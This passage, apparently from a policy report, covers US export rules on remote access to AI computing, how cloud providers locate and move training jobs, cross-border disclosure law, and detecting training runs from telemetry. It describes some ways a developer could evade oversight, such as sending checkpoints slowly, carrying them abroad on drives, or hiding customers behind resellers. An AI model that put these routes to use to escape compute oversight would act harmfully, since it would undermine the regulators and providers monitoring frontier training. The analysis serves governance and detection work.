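The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS reads "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble also requires a licence when a data centre's customer is unrestricted but trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to one. The last condition may be the widest. Read literally, it could cover a Japanese company that trains a model in Malaysia and licenses it to a carmaker in Shanghai, even if nobody at the carmaker logs in to the data centre.

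The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, which would normally give exporters an incentive not to ask questions. BIS has tried to remove that incentive. Export law already treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and the new rule also requires a chip seller to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

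The pressure therefore passes from chip suppliers to data centres and their resellers. If a data centre cannot name its reseller's customers, it cannot satisfy its chip supplier, which then needs a licence to ship. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers are expected to keep records of the data centre's checks, so BIS could later ask a company in California for evidence about tenants in Thailand.

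The rule also applies to a data centre that already has all the chips it wants. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. The data centre's operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. Suppliers that ship without a licence must notify operators of this requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

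An operator cannot stay under the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

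Recommender systems are exempt. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which posts a social network puts first, and BIS does not see them as the same kind of threat. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the exemption covers only systems that do nothing except rank, filter or suggest, so a program that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. It is hard to verify from outside the job that a system qualifies, since the same GPUs could rank products and later train a chatbot.

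Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies before the rule appeared must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, if they wish to continue, or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that applying by that date is not enough.

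### A reseller in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor that it filled with Nvidia B300 GPUs in early 2026. One tenant, a Singaporean reseller, rents six racks containing 432 GPUs, with a combined TPP of 23.3 million. The reseller administers the servers and rents two racks, or about 7.8 million TPP, to each of three customers. One is the Singapore subsidiary of an online retailer based in Hangzhou, which uses its racks to recommend products. Another is a start-up owned by its Singaporean founders, which is training a language model for a client in Shenzhen. The third is a Thai bank.

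The operator in Johor knows the reseller's name, the number of racks, the hours and the power they draw. If it analysed its switch records as the Huawei Cloud engineers did with LLMPrism, it might notice three groups of machines that never exchange data, and guess that the reseller has at least three jobs running. Those records would not reveal a customer in Hangzhou or Shenzhen. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the questions an operator now faces, such as who benefits from the computing, rather than who signed for it. Other companies hold the records that would answer most of these questions.

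| Fact the operator needs | Why it matters | Where the operator can find it | What its own measurements add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses each pair of racks | Any of them could be a restricted company | The reseller's customer list | Perhaps the number of separate jobs |
| The retailer's ultimate parent | A headquarters in Hangzhou makes the subsidiary restricted | Group accounts or the reseller's KYC file | Nothing |
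| Whom the start-up is training for | Training for a restricted company counts | The start-up's contract with its client | At most, a large transfer to an address in China |
| Whether the retailer's racks only run recommendations | The exemption depends on it | A written declaration from the retailer | Hints about the type of job |
| Whether the same customers rent at linked sites | The threshold covers linked sites together | The customers' contracts with other operators | Usage at the operator's own sites |

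Whether anyone needs a licence depends on the answers. If the retailer's racks are used only to recommend products and the supplier has reported this to BIS, only the start-up seems to count, and its 7.8 million TPP is under the threshold. If the retailer also runs a shopping chatbot on its racks, the exemption no longer applies. The two customers then have 15.6 million TPP between them, though neither has 12 million alone. If the start-up takes over the bank's two racks, it has 15.6 million by itself. The operator in Johor would then need a licence, even though no chips have moved, its contract with the reseller is unchanged and its power meter readings may be much the same.

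The operator's contract with the reseller therefore has to let it demand the names, parent companies and purposes of the reseller's customers, hear of changes before they happen, inspect the evidence and suspend service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that existing contracts for computing capacity may include none of these rights. The reseller also has a commercial reason to resist, because an operator that knows who the customers are could offer to serve them directly.

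If the reseller refuses, the Malaysian company cannot answer its own chip supplier, but it at least knows that the information is missing. A false list is a harder problem, because the operator may believe it and so lack the knowledge the rule depends on. The best defence is to compare documents from different sources. Invoices, bank transfers and tax filings should all agree on who pays for the start-up's racks, and a client in Shenzhen would find it harder to keep its name out of all of them than out of a single declaration.

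### What lawyers find unclear

The most practical uncertainty is whether the operator in Johor should add the retailer's computing to the start-up's. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly settle whether access for separate restricted customers counts together. BIS's preamble describes supplying "an entity", in the singular, while most law firms' summaries of the licence requirement refer to "companies", but neither wording decides the matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer tells operators that they will need a way to measure TPP across their entire customer base. This is sensible advice, because an operator that adds up all its customers' computing can only err by applying for a licence it didn't need.

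The 90-day deadline uses the phrase "significant volume" without defining it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) considers it reasonable to expect the phrase to include anything above 12 million TPP, and Jones Day describes the deadline as applying above that threshold. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that a licence authorises something otherwise forbidden, and the rule does not specify which prohibition an existing data centre would break by continuing to serve the same customers with the same chips. The main licence requirement applies to exports and transfers, and such a data centre may not have made either.

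Ownership is another weak point. According to BIS's own summary, a company is restricted based on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. But the required KYC checks cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, so that companies can't escape the restrictions through restructurings and spin-offs. Jones Day go further and describe companies that such people own or control as restricted themselves. Holland & Knight think BIS may be extending the term "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

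A Singaporean company may have no parent company but a majority shareholder who lives in Beijing. The KYC checks should find that shareholder, but it is unclear what the operator should do next. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to review their customers for ownership or control from the listed countries, which would at least identify the doubtful cases.

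BIS has a separate rule for affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

### Whether BIS can regulate a computing service

Lawyers also disagree about whether BIS had the power to make the rule. BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the agency says lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and restrict items going to particular foreign persons and end uses. An hour of computing on a chip in somebody else's building is much harder to describe as an item than the chip itself.

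BIS used to agree that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the agency advised this in January 2009 and again in 2014. WilmerHale quote its reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud access but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale take this support as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law.

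BIS, on the other hand, call the rule a logical extension of existing controls, since companies in the listed countries already could not receive the chips themselves. The form of the rule supports this argument, because the licence attaches to the hardware and the rental service is the end use that makes a shipment unlawful, much as a weapons programme might be for a machine tool. In their press release, BIS (2026) likewise describe the rule's purpose as preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions.

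This is a good argument for new shipments, where a seller exports a physical object and knows what the buyer will do with it. It is much weaker for chips that are already installed, because BIS has to treat a new customer's login as a transfer of the machine, even though the machine hasn't moved and the same company still possesses it. If a court accepted the argument only for shipments, chip sellers would still have to ask about their customers' customers, but an operator that already had its chips would face much less legal risk.

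The other dispute is about what an existing rule already required. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. BIS now maintains that this always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total computing. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose it voluntarily.

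An operator has to apply both the older test and the new one, because a customer can meet one without meeting the other. A restricted company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre has 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but it has 60 per cent of the computing and so meets the older test. One that rents 5,000 of 100,000 H100s has only 5 per cent of the computing, too little to meet the older test, but its 79 million TPP is more than six times the new threshold. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reported that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, which seems to refer to the older test.

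BIS can point to the word "for", which should mean more than "to". Morrison Foerster nevertheless calls its claims about earlier deployments contestable, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access. The National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing as a service. The critics have the better case, because a company that read "for an entity" alongside the advice of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think renting out chips was lawful.

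An operator deciding whether to disclose anything would have to work out what share of its computing each restricted company used in, say, 2024. It can calculate each account's share from its old bills. Whether it can name the companies behind those accounts depends on what it asked the account holders at the time.

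## Establishing where a job runs and whether it can move

The American rule of November 2026 applies only to chips outside the United States, so a provider has to know which country each job is in. It can usually tell this from its records for any given hour. However, a developer can stop a run in one country and continue it in another on the same day, so the provider needs records for the whole run.

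### From an account to a building

A provider locates a job by combining several records. Account records list the virtual machines (VMs) or whole servers that the customer rents. Placement records show which physical server each VM occupied, and when. The provider's hardware inventory gives the server's rack and building, and the building's address gives the country.

The tenant sees much less of this chain. It chooses a region, which *Compute North vs. Compute South* describes as a group of connected data centres that the provider names after a nearby city. Most regions contain several zones, which Microsoft defines as separate physical locations, each with its own power, cooling and network. A zone may contain more than one data centre, so its name doesn't identify a building.

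Some customers can see the location of their machines in more detail. Google Cloud's *View the physical location of a Compute Engine instance* describes what is available for its larger GPU machines. Customers don't get an address, but they get the name of a cluster and three codes, which identify a block of servers, a smaller group within the block and the server itself. The codes are specific to the customer's organisation or project.

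Amazon Web Services (AWS) also scrambles its codes differently for each account. According to AWS's *InstanceTopology*, two customers on the same server would see different codes for the network equipment above it, so comparing codes would not reveal that they share a server.

The codes help customers place machines that exchange a lot of data close together. In an example from AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works*, two machines that share a code at the lowest level of the network are near each other, while machines that share only the top-level code are further apart. Customers can therefore learn how close together their machines are without learning which building the machines are in.

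| Level | What the tenant sees | What the provider has |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Its name, type and running hours | The same, for every tenant |
| Physical server | For some machine types, a code | The server's identity and its history of tenants |
| Rack or group of racks | For some machine types, a code | The position in the building |
| Building | Nothing more exact than the zone | The address |
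| Region and country | The region, which normally implies the country | Both |

A developer that takes over a whole site, as OpenAI did at Abilene, knows the address. A regulator could learn the region and zone of a training run from a tenant with a few thousand accelerators in a shared region, but would have to ask the provider for the building.

### How live migration works

A provider can move a running VM to another physical server with almost no interruption, a process called live migration. It does this to repair or update the first server, or to get the VM off hardware that is about to fail. Microsoft also moves VMs to pack them more efficiently onto its servers.

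Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* sets out the steps:

1. The provider's software picks a new server and creates an empty VM on it.
2. It copies the VM's memory to the new server while the VM keeps running on the old one. The VM keeps changing its memory, so the software tracks the changes and copies those parts again.
3. When further copying would gain little, the software pauses the VM and sends whatever is left. The pause typically lasts much less than a second.
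4. The VM resumes on the new server. The old server forwards network traffic until the network has registered the new location, and then the software deletes the old copy.

The VM keeps its network addresses and settings, so programs inside it can carry on as before. The provider's records show the move, and Google also logs it where the customer can read it. Microsoft says that more than 90 per cent of the VMs in its Azure cloud are eligible for such a move, and that the pause typically lasts no more than five seconds.

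Ordinary cloud workloads often move between servers while running, but those that train large models mostly don't. Google Cloud does not live-migrate bare-metal servers or VMs that use GPUs or Google's own TPU accelerators. It also excludes VMs that use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read and write another's memory without going through the operating system. Large training clusters rely on RDMA to exchange results quickly. Google says live migration would severely slow such work and that it is better to restart from a saved copy.

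Microsoft excludes its N series from live migration, and its guide to older machine types shows that this series includes its GPU machines. The Russian provider Yandex Cloud also excludes VMs with GPUs, according to its *Live migration* page, updated in February 2026. AWS's *How host maintenance works for Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* describes some moves that keep the VM running and others that restart it, but doesn't list which GPU machines fall into each group.

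The distance is limited too. Google, AWS and Yandex all describe moves to another server in the same zone. A VM that moves this way stays in the same region and country.

When a server with GPUs needs maintenance, Google stops the VM and restarts it afterwards. Google Cloud says this typically happens every two weeks. Customers usually get an hour's notice, but ten minutes for some newer machine types. Anyone training a model on these machines already needs software that can save a run and restart it, and the same software lets them restart the run somewhere else.

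### Research on moving GPU jobs

The providers' limits could be overcome, since they exist partly because ordinary migration tools can't read the data held on a GPU. *CRIUgpu* (2025) uses a newer feature of GPU drivers to save the state of a running program, including what is on the GPU, without changing the program. The paper reports tests on language models including LLaMA 3.

Other systems move parts of a large job while the rest waits briefly. *MonkeyTree* (2026) does this to relieve congestion in clusters that several tenants share. In its prototype of five servers with one GPU each, saving 12 gigabytes of training state to another server's memory took 3.93 seconds, the largest part of the delay. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports moves that take seconds, using a system that sends the state directly from one GPU to another.

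The largest test is in *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a project of Alibaba and two American universities. A server that joins a running job normally makes all the others wait while it loads software and sets up connections. TrainMover does most of this in the background. The new server does a trial run of a training step on its own, using recorded data in place of messages from the other servers. When it is ready, the job pauses, the new server copies the state of the one it replaces, and training continues. The pause lasted about 20 seconds on a job with 1,024 GPUs.

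These systems move work between servers on a fast network, usually to spare machines in the same cluster. They show that the list of servers in a run can change often, but not that anyone can move a whole run to another country without stopping it. Lao and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 run, on up to 16,000 GPUs, failed once every 2.7 hours on average. At that rate it would have failed about 480 times in 54 days, with many of those failures requiring a replacement machine. A provider that recorded only the servers in use on the first day would have an incomplete record of where the run took place.

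### Whether a run could drift across a border

Live migration can't gradually move a large run to another country unnoticed, a common worry, because it stays within a zone and mostly excludes accelerators. If a provider extended a system like TrainMover to distant sites and replaced the servers one at a time, it would need as many free accelerators abroad as the run uses. During the move, the run would be split between the two countries, and every step would have to wait for messages to cross the border.

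Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *MAST* that the network between Meta's regions had about a tenth of the capacity of the network between data centres within a region. They write that splitting one training job across regions would result in "unacceptable performance".

Meta has since spread single runs over longer distances, but only with careful engineering. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since Llama 4. Its engineers kept the heaviest communication inside each building and let only 11.3 per cent of traffic pass between buildings. They now want to train across regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart, and have built a test cluster with up to 500 kilometres of coiled fibre to study the delays that distance causes.

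A run could straddle a border at such distances. The strait between Singapore and Johor, for example, is only about a kilometre wide. But somebody would have to reserve accelerators on both sides, lease a very fast connection between them and divide the model to suit it. The provider or providers would have records of all this. An unnoticed drift across the border is therefore much less plausible than a deliberate move, which doesn't need any of this new technology.

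### Stopping a run and restarting it elsewhere

The simplest way to move a run is to save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the run's state, and load it at another site. The developer first rents enough accelerators at the new site and copies the software and training data there. It then stops the run at the end of a step, copies the checkpoint and restarts from the next step, which delays the run but loses no training progress.

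The size of the checkpoint depends mainly on the number of parameters. In a common arrangement, each parameter takes 14 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the value the chips use in most of their arithmetic
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of it
- 8 bytes for two running averages that determine how much to adjust it

A model with a trillion parameters would then have a checkpoint of 14 terabytes (TB), or 112,000 gigabits. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would transfer it in 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

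The figure of 14 bytes per parameter is only a guide. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) reports a checkpoint of 24.2 gigabytes for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, or about 13 bytes per parameter, and one of 274 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion, or about 34 bytes per parameter. At 34 bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter checkpoint would take 45 minutes to copy.

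Adding GPUs doesn't necessarily make the checkpoint larger. When several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, the copies match after every step, so the developer needs to save only one (Tomei, Mayer and colleagues, *Green Distributed AI Training*, 2025).

The table gives transfer times for the checkpoint, for the weights alone at 2 bytes each, and for a training text of 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at 4 bytes each.

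| Connection | Weights alone, 2 TB | Full checkpoint, 14 TB | Training text, 120 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 31 hours | 11 days |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours | 27 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 40 minutes |

The training text takes the longest to copy, but the developer can copy it weeks in advance, while training continues at the old site. Images and video would take up far more space than text.

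Restarting a production job with 8,192 GPUs also takes an average of 6.47 minutes, according to Lao and colleagues, including the time to find replacement machines, load the checkpoint and reconnect everything. Added to the 19-minute transfer, that makes about 25 minutes, or 0.02 per cent of a 90-day run. A first start at an unfamiliar site would probably take much longer. Developers tune how they divide a model across GPUs to suit a particular cluster, and would have to redo some of that work if the new site had different chips or a different network.

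Tomei and colleagues are more pessimistic about moving distributed jobs. They wanted to move work between small data centres to use surplus renewable electricity, and required each move to take less than a tenth of the time the surplus lasted. They found that a move used negligible electricity and that time was the limit. But they analysed only jobs that fit on one GPU, arguing that the delays of reassembling and transferring a distributed job would dominate. That may be right for jobs that move every few hours, but a developer that moves a 90-day run once can easily accept a delay of an hour or even a day.

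### Where a large run could go

Lack of spare capacity is a bigger obstacle than the transfer. A developer that wants to move a run on 50,000 accelerators needs about 50,000 more at the destination, and few places have that many to spare.

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped the possible destinations by recording the regions of the three largest American and three largest Chinese cloud providers. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of those, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Nvidia's H100, then its best chip for training, was available in only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

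The distribution of GPU regions has changed a great deal since the 2023 census. Malaysia and Indonesia then had three between them, all with chips from 2017. Indonesia now has Oracle's Batam site, one of the world's largest AI data centres. The census also left out Google's TPUs and specialised providers such as CoreWeave.

A list of cloud regions doesn't show how many accelerators each one has. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, and none would or could give numbers, which providers treat as highly confidential. An investigator looking for a run that had left one country could still make a fairly short list of places that could take it, but would need the providers' help to find out which places had free capacity that week.

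### The traces of a move

Suppose a developer moves a run on 20,000 GPUs from one region to another. The provider's ordinary records would change at both ends.

| Record | Old site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | 20,000 GPUs become free | The same account takes a similar number |
| Billing | Hourly charges stop | Hourly charges start |
| Traffic | About 14 TB leaves, soon after the run stops | About 14 TB arrives, shortly before the run restarts |
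| Power | Falls sharply | Rises sharply |

Providers commonly charge for data moved between regions, so the transfer may also appear on the bill. Even routine moves leave records. When AWS replaces a faulty server that a customer has reserved, it sends the customer a notice with the IDs of the old and new servers. According to AWS's *Host maintenance for Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host*, AWS stops charging for the old server as soon as the replacement process begins and starts charging for the new one when it becomes available.

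If one provider owns both sites, it can easily match a job's departure from one with its arrival at the other. If the sites belong to different providers, the first knows only that a customer has left and the second only that one has arrived, and both events are routine. Linking them would require access to both providers' records, and would be harder if the developer used a different company name at the new site.

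The transfer itself is ambiguous, because developers also copy checkpoints to other regions as backups and send finished models to regions near their users. Its size may help distinguish a finished model from a checkpoint, since a model needs only its weights to answer users' requests but more data to continue training. For a trillion-parameter model, a 2 TB transfer would fit a model going into service, while 14 TB suggests that somebody wants to be able to continue training it.

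A developer could try to hide the transfer by sending it slowly. Sending 14 TB over a week takes an average of only 185 megabits per second, which would hardly stand out. But nearly every weight changes at every step, so a copy that takes a week to send is a week out of date when it arrives. The developer would have to leave its accelerators idle for that week or repeat the week's training.

It could also download the checkpoint to its own office and carry it abroad, since a single large hard drive can hold 14 TB. The old provider would then see the data leave but not where it ended up.

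### Schedulers that choose the site

In all these cases the tenant decides to move the job. Some companies have built schedulers that automatically choose where a job runs. Microsoft's Singularity was the most ambitious. Shukla and colleagues described it as a service that could pause any training job, move it to another data centre or region and resume it where it stopped, without changes to the customer's program.

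Singularity's software sat between the program and the GPU and passed on each command, so it could track which parts of the GPU's memory were in use. Before a move, it waited until no messages were travelling between GPUs. It then saved the state of every process and GPU, uploaded it to storage and rebuilt the job on other machines. In the tests, the whole process took 28 to 141 seconds. For the largest model, the upload and download took 98 of the 141 seconds. These jobs used at most 32 GPUs, so the results are weak evidence about a run with tens of thousands.

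Jobs are less mobile under Meta's later scheduler, MAST. Choudhury and colleagues explain that employees submit a job without naming a region, and MAST chooses one that has both free GPUs and the training data. To prepare for this, it copies popular data to several regions every day. MAST can stop a low-priority job to make room for a more important one, and saves a checkpoint first. But it keeps all the parts of a job together, and the published design focuses on choosing a good place at the start. With MAST, demand for GPUs from high-priority jobs in the most overloaded region fell from 2.63 times the supply to 0.98 times.

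With a scheduler like this, the engineer who submitted the job may not know which country it ran in. The scheduler has to pick a location to start the job, so the company can look it up afterwards. A regulator that didn't trust Meta, which owns both the scheduler and the models, would still want a check that didn't depend on the company's records. Choudhury and colleagues write that customers on public clouds still have to choose the region themselves.

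### Physical place and legal authority

Which government can demand information about a job depends on more than the building it runs in. At least four places matter, and they can all be in different countries. For example, an American provider might run a data centre in Sweden through a Swedish subsidiary and rent 10,000 GPUs there to an Indian company, while the engineer who manages the training run logs in from Canada.

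| Place | Country | Record that shows it | What a government there could do, with the right legal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Sweden | Placement records and inventory | Inspect the building, seize equipment, or demand records from the subsidiary |
| Provider's headquarters | United States | Company register | Order the parent to produce records that it controls abroad |
| Customer's headquarters | India | KYC file | Order the customer to explain what it is training |
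| User | Canada | Login address, which the user can disguise | Question the engineer |

If the Indian company moves the run to the provider's region in Texas, within about an hour Sweden no longer has authority over the machines it runs on. The other three rows don't change. American law now applies to the building as well as to the provider, and the Swedish authorities are left with whatever records the subsidiary has kept.

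Heim and colleagues give more weight to the legal entity that operates the data centres than to their physical location. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states with the hardware on their own territory are better placed to impose rules, because other states may contest attempts to enforce a law abroad.

A government that wants to find out about a run often needs only authority over the provider, because a company can send records from anywhere. Control over the territory matters more if the provider refuses to cooperate, because police can enter a building in their own country and switch the machines off. Heim and colleagues accept that a scheme in one country alone could push AI development towards places with weaker oversight, and this concern is stronger because checkpoints are easy to move.

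### When disclosure laws conflict

Suppose American investigators suspect that the Indian company is secretly training a model for a client in China, and want the provider's records. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Congress passed the act after Microsoft refused to produce emails stored in Ireland.

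Under the Act, investigators need a subpoena for basic details such as the customer's name, means of payment, and login times and network addresses. They need a court order for most other records about the customer. These probably include the account's placement histories and power readings, though the Act was written with email in mind, not GPU clusters. The customer's own files, such as its code and checkpoints, normally require a warrant, and the provider may hold them only in encrypted form.

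European law can conflict with an American order to disclose data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an order from a foreign court or agency to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The regulation has exceptions, including one for important reasons of public interest, but a provider can't assume that an American order qualifies for one. It could face contempt proceedings in the United States if it refuses and a European fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it complies.

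The conflict is narrower for oversight of training runs than for emails, because the GDPR protects only information about people. In the example, it would cover the Canadian engineer's name and login address if the Swedish subsidiary handles them, even though the engineer isn't European. It would not normally cover the Indian company's name, the number of GPUs, the building they were in or the power they drew. Checkpoints and training data are harder cases, since either may contain information about many people.

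The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, partly closes this gap. It requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if disclosure would break European or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may hand over such data only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, such as requiring the order to be specific and letting a court review the provider's objections. The Act's protection is less clear for the provider's own measurements of a customer's job than for the customer's files.

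American law also generally forbids providers to give the contents of customers' files directly to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. The American parent might therefore object if Swedish investigators asked for the checkpoint, even though the disks were in Sweden.

Britain and Australia have such agreements, which remove some of the legal barriers. The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge an order for a foreign customer's files if complying would break the law of a country with an agreement. For other countries, the provider can ask an American court to weigh the foreign law against the needs of the investigation, or ask the investigators to use a mutual legal assistance treaty. Requests under these treaties often take months, and a 90-day run could be over by then.

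A provider can avoid part of the conflict by storing personal details separately from records of machines and usage. It could then give the American investigators the Indian company's name, the address in Sweden and the number of GPU-hours while a court considered whether they should also have the engineer's name.

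## Telling a training run from other work

Placement records show which machines a job used and where they were. To find out what the machines were doing without reading the customer's code, the provider has to infer it from telemetry, the measurements that hardware and software report as they run. Engineers call this workload classification. For oversight, the aim is to distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work, such as rendering a film or simulating the weather.

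### The rhythm of a training step

A training step starts with a forward pass, which runs a batch of examples through the model, as inference does. The backward pass then works out each weight's share of the error, using about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer updates the weights. Training on a page of text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it in inference.

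This ratio alone does not identify training, because the provider doesn't know how many pages the model is processing. A chip that serves a popular chatbot can be as busy as one that trains. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, another simple measure, would do better. They tried 286 deliberately awkward configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 fell within the range typical of training.

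Changes in activity over time are more informative. In a large run, all the chips use much less power while they wait for one another's results at the end of a step. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows this effect on eight servers training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The power draw of all eight followed a square wave, with regular drops when they synchronised.

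The drops in power add up across a training cluster because its servers work in step. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large training cluster may shed 80 to 95 per cent of its load in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the swing for 100,000 H100s at about 67 megawatts. Requests to a chatbot service arrive and finish at different times, so changes in the power use of individual servers largely cancel out.

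Two sites that share a training run should show the same rhythm in their power use, even if they are connected to different parts of the grid. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes looking for this pattern in measurements grid operators already collect. It describes the exchange of results as a brief spike in power, whereas the measurements on H100 servers show a drop. A classifier could use a regular pattern of either kind.

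A meter needs at least two readings per training step to record the rhythm, and the resonance paper gives a typical step as one to ten seconds. The power meters on Microsoft's rows of racks report every two seconds, so they could follow only steps of four seconds or more. Readings once a second would be enough for steps of two seconds or more. Network switches can time each burst of traffic much more precisely, so their records are useful for runs with shorter steps.

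Low internet traffic is another clue that a job is a training run, which reads its examples from storage inside the data centre, whereas a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends back answers. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to combine low outside traffic with tens of thousands of accelerators, regular communication between them and fairly constant use of their capacity. Other jobs can have any one of these features. A weather simulation also runs steadily, synchronises regularly and exchanges little data with the internet, but few such simulations occupy tens of thousands of AI chips.

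### Practices that blur the signature

That description best fits pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Developers now also do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

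In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at tasks, which is inference, and its weights are then updated using the results. Some developers use the same chips for both steps, so the job alternates between two signatures. Others have one group of chips produce attempts continuously while a second group updates the weights and sends the new version back. A classifier that examines one GPU at a time would correctly label the first group's chips as running inference but miss that they are part of a training run. The provider might still find the link in its switch records, since the two groups have to exchange attempts and weights. Outside traffic is also a less reliable clue if the model is practising on websites or other online services.

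Power smoothing removes another part of the signature, the pulses in power use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this in a cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Meta worried that large power swings could destabilise the electricity grid or damage its own equipment, so it runs a small program on every GPU that performs useless calculations. The program draws up to about 800 watts and gives way when the real job needs the chip. The pulses disappeared from the cluster's power readings, and training slowed by less than 3 per cent.

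Meta did this to protect the grid, not to hide anything. But a provider that relied on power swings to recognise training would miss a run on such a cluster. It would have to use network traffic instead, where the rhythm remains because the chips still have to exchange their results. A tenant's request for power smoothing would also be a clue, since the jobs that need it most are large and synchronised.

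### From a size filter to an investigation

Heim and colleagues proposed a procedure that uses other information as well as the signature, and its first step needs no telemetry. The provider lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and ignores customers who rent anything smaller. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A provider looking for such runs might examine every customer with more than 10,000 H100s, to allow for longer runs and better efficiency.

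The provider then runs known jobs on each of these configurations, records their telemetry and uses the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. Providers with similar hardware could pool their recordings. Before a customer starts work, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks the customer to declare what the machines are for. The provider then uses the classifier to check the declaration against the telemetry, and staff investigate any mismatch or uncertain result.

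If a customer declares that it is training a large model, the provider doesn't need to classify the workload and can move on to the size of the run. The classifier matters for customers who say they are doing something else.

Suppose a tenant with 30,000 GPUs declares it is serving a chatbot. The provider would expect many small groups of machines, each running its own copy of the model, with internet traffic that rises and falls over the day. If the provider's switches show 24,000 GPUs exchanging a large burst of data every eight seconds, with hardly any traffic from outside, the declaration is probably wrong or out of date. The provider could ask how many requests the service handled that week and compare the answer with its own traffic records. The tenant may have an innocent explanation, such as a scientific simulation, which it could support with the job's logs.

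Even if a provider correctly identifies training on every GPU in a cluster, the cluster could be running many small experiments instead of one large run. To judge the size of any one job, the provider first has to group the machines that work together, as the Huawei Cloud engineers did from switch records.

### What nine driver counters reveal

Rahman and Tajdari carried out a much broader test than earlier researchers of whether a classifier can pick out training. They used nine counters that Nvidia's driver software makes available on all the company's GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016:

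- how busy the GPU's cores are, and how busy its memory is
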